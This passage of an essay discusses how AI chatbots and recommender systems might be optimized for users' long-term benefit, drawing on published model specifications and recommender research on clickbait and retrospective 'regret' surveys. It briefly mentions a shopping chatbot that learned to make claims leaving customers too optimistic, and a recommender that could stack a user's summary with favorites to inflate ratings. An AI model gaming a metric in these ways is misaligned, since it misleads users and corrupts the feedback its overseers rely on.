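Both companies now describe goals that go well beyond immediate approval. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public rules for how its models should behave. These include a commitment to optimize replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character Claude should have, and Anthropic trains Claude on it. The document distinguishes helpfulness from pleasing the user. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give appropriate weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives.

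Both companies present these as intentions and acknowledge that their models may fall short. Measuring "benefit" and "flourishing" is a harder problem. A company can count the minutes someone spends with a chatbot, but it needs another measure to decide which of those minutes were non-beneficial. If it asks the user right after the conversation, it is using immediate ratings again, and if it lets the chatbot decide, the chatbot may override the user's own view of what is good for them.

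### Asking users what they regret

Companies that recommend videos, articles and posts have dealt with this problem for longer. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how early recommender systems often maximized clicks, which rewarded sensational headlines on disappointing articles. Yahoo and Facebook responded by also measuring how long people stayed on a page before coming back. Facebook and others later had people label examples of clickbait and trained software to recognize it.

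Each correction can create a new problem. Stray and colleagues warn that a company that switches from maximizing clicks to maximizing time in its app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. In 2017 and 2018, Facebook changed several of its systems to account for "meaningful social interactions", its stand-in for well-being. When Stray and colleagues wrote, nobody had published evidence on whether this had made users better off.

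They suggest asking people to look back. Once a month, a platform could show a user what it had recommended and how she had used it, give her time to think, and ask how happy she was with it or how well it fitted her goals. Technology companies have used versions of this idea, sometimes called "the regret test". One reason to expect the results to differ from click data is that many people report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect.

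The summary is the best part of the proposal because with it the user doesn't have to rely on memory alone. If it showed that she had watched for 46 hours, she would find it hard to ignore the duration. But the recommender system shouldn't choose what goes into the summary, because it could fill the summary with her favorite videos.

Users can also regret their time for different reasons. One user might regret her 46 hours because she kept watching long after she stopped enjoying it. Another might have enjoyed every hour and regret them only because she thinks she ought to read more. A defender of momentary pleasure would see a problem only in the first case, while Sumner would take both seriously. The platform could often tell the two apart by asking users why they regretted the time and comparing their answers with ratings from random moments while they watched.

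A platform would still get only one such answer per user each month, compared with thousands of clicks. It could train software to predict the monthly answers from daily behavior and use the predictions to choose videos. But a recommender system that maximized the predictions would tend to favor videos whose predictions were too high, much as the shopping chatbot learned to make claims that left customers too optimistic. The platform would have to keep collecting real monthly answers and leave some out of the training data to check whether people were as happy with their month as the software predicted.
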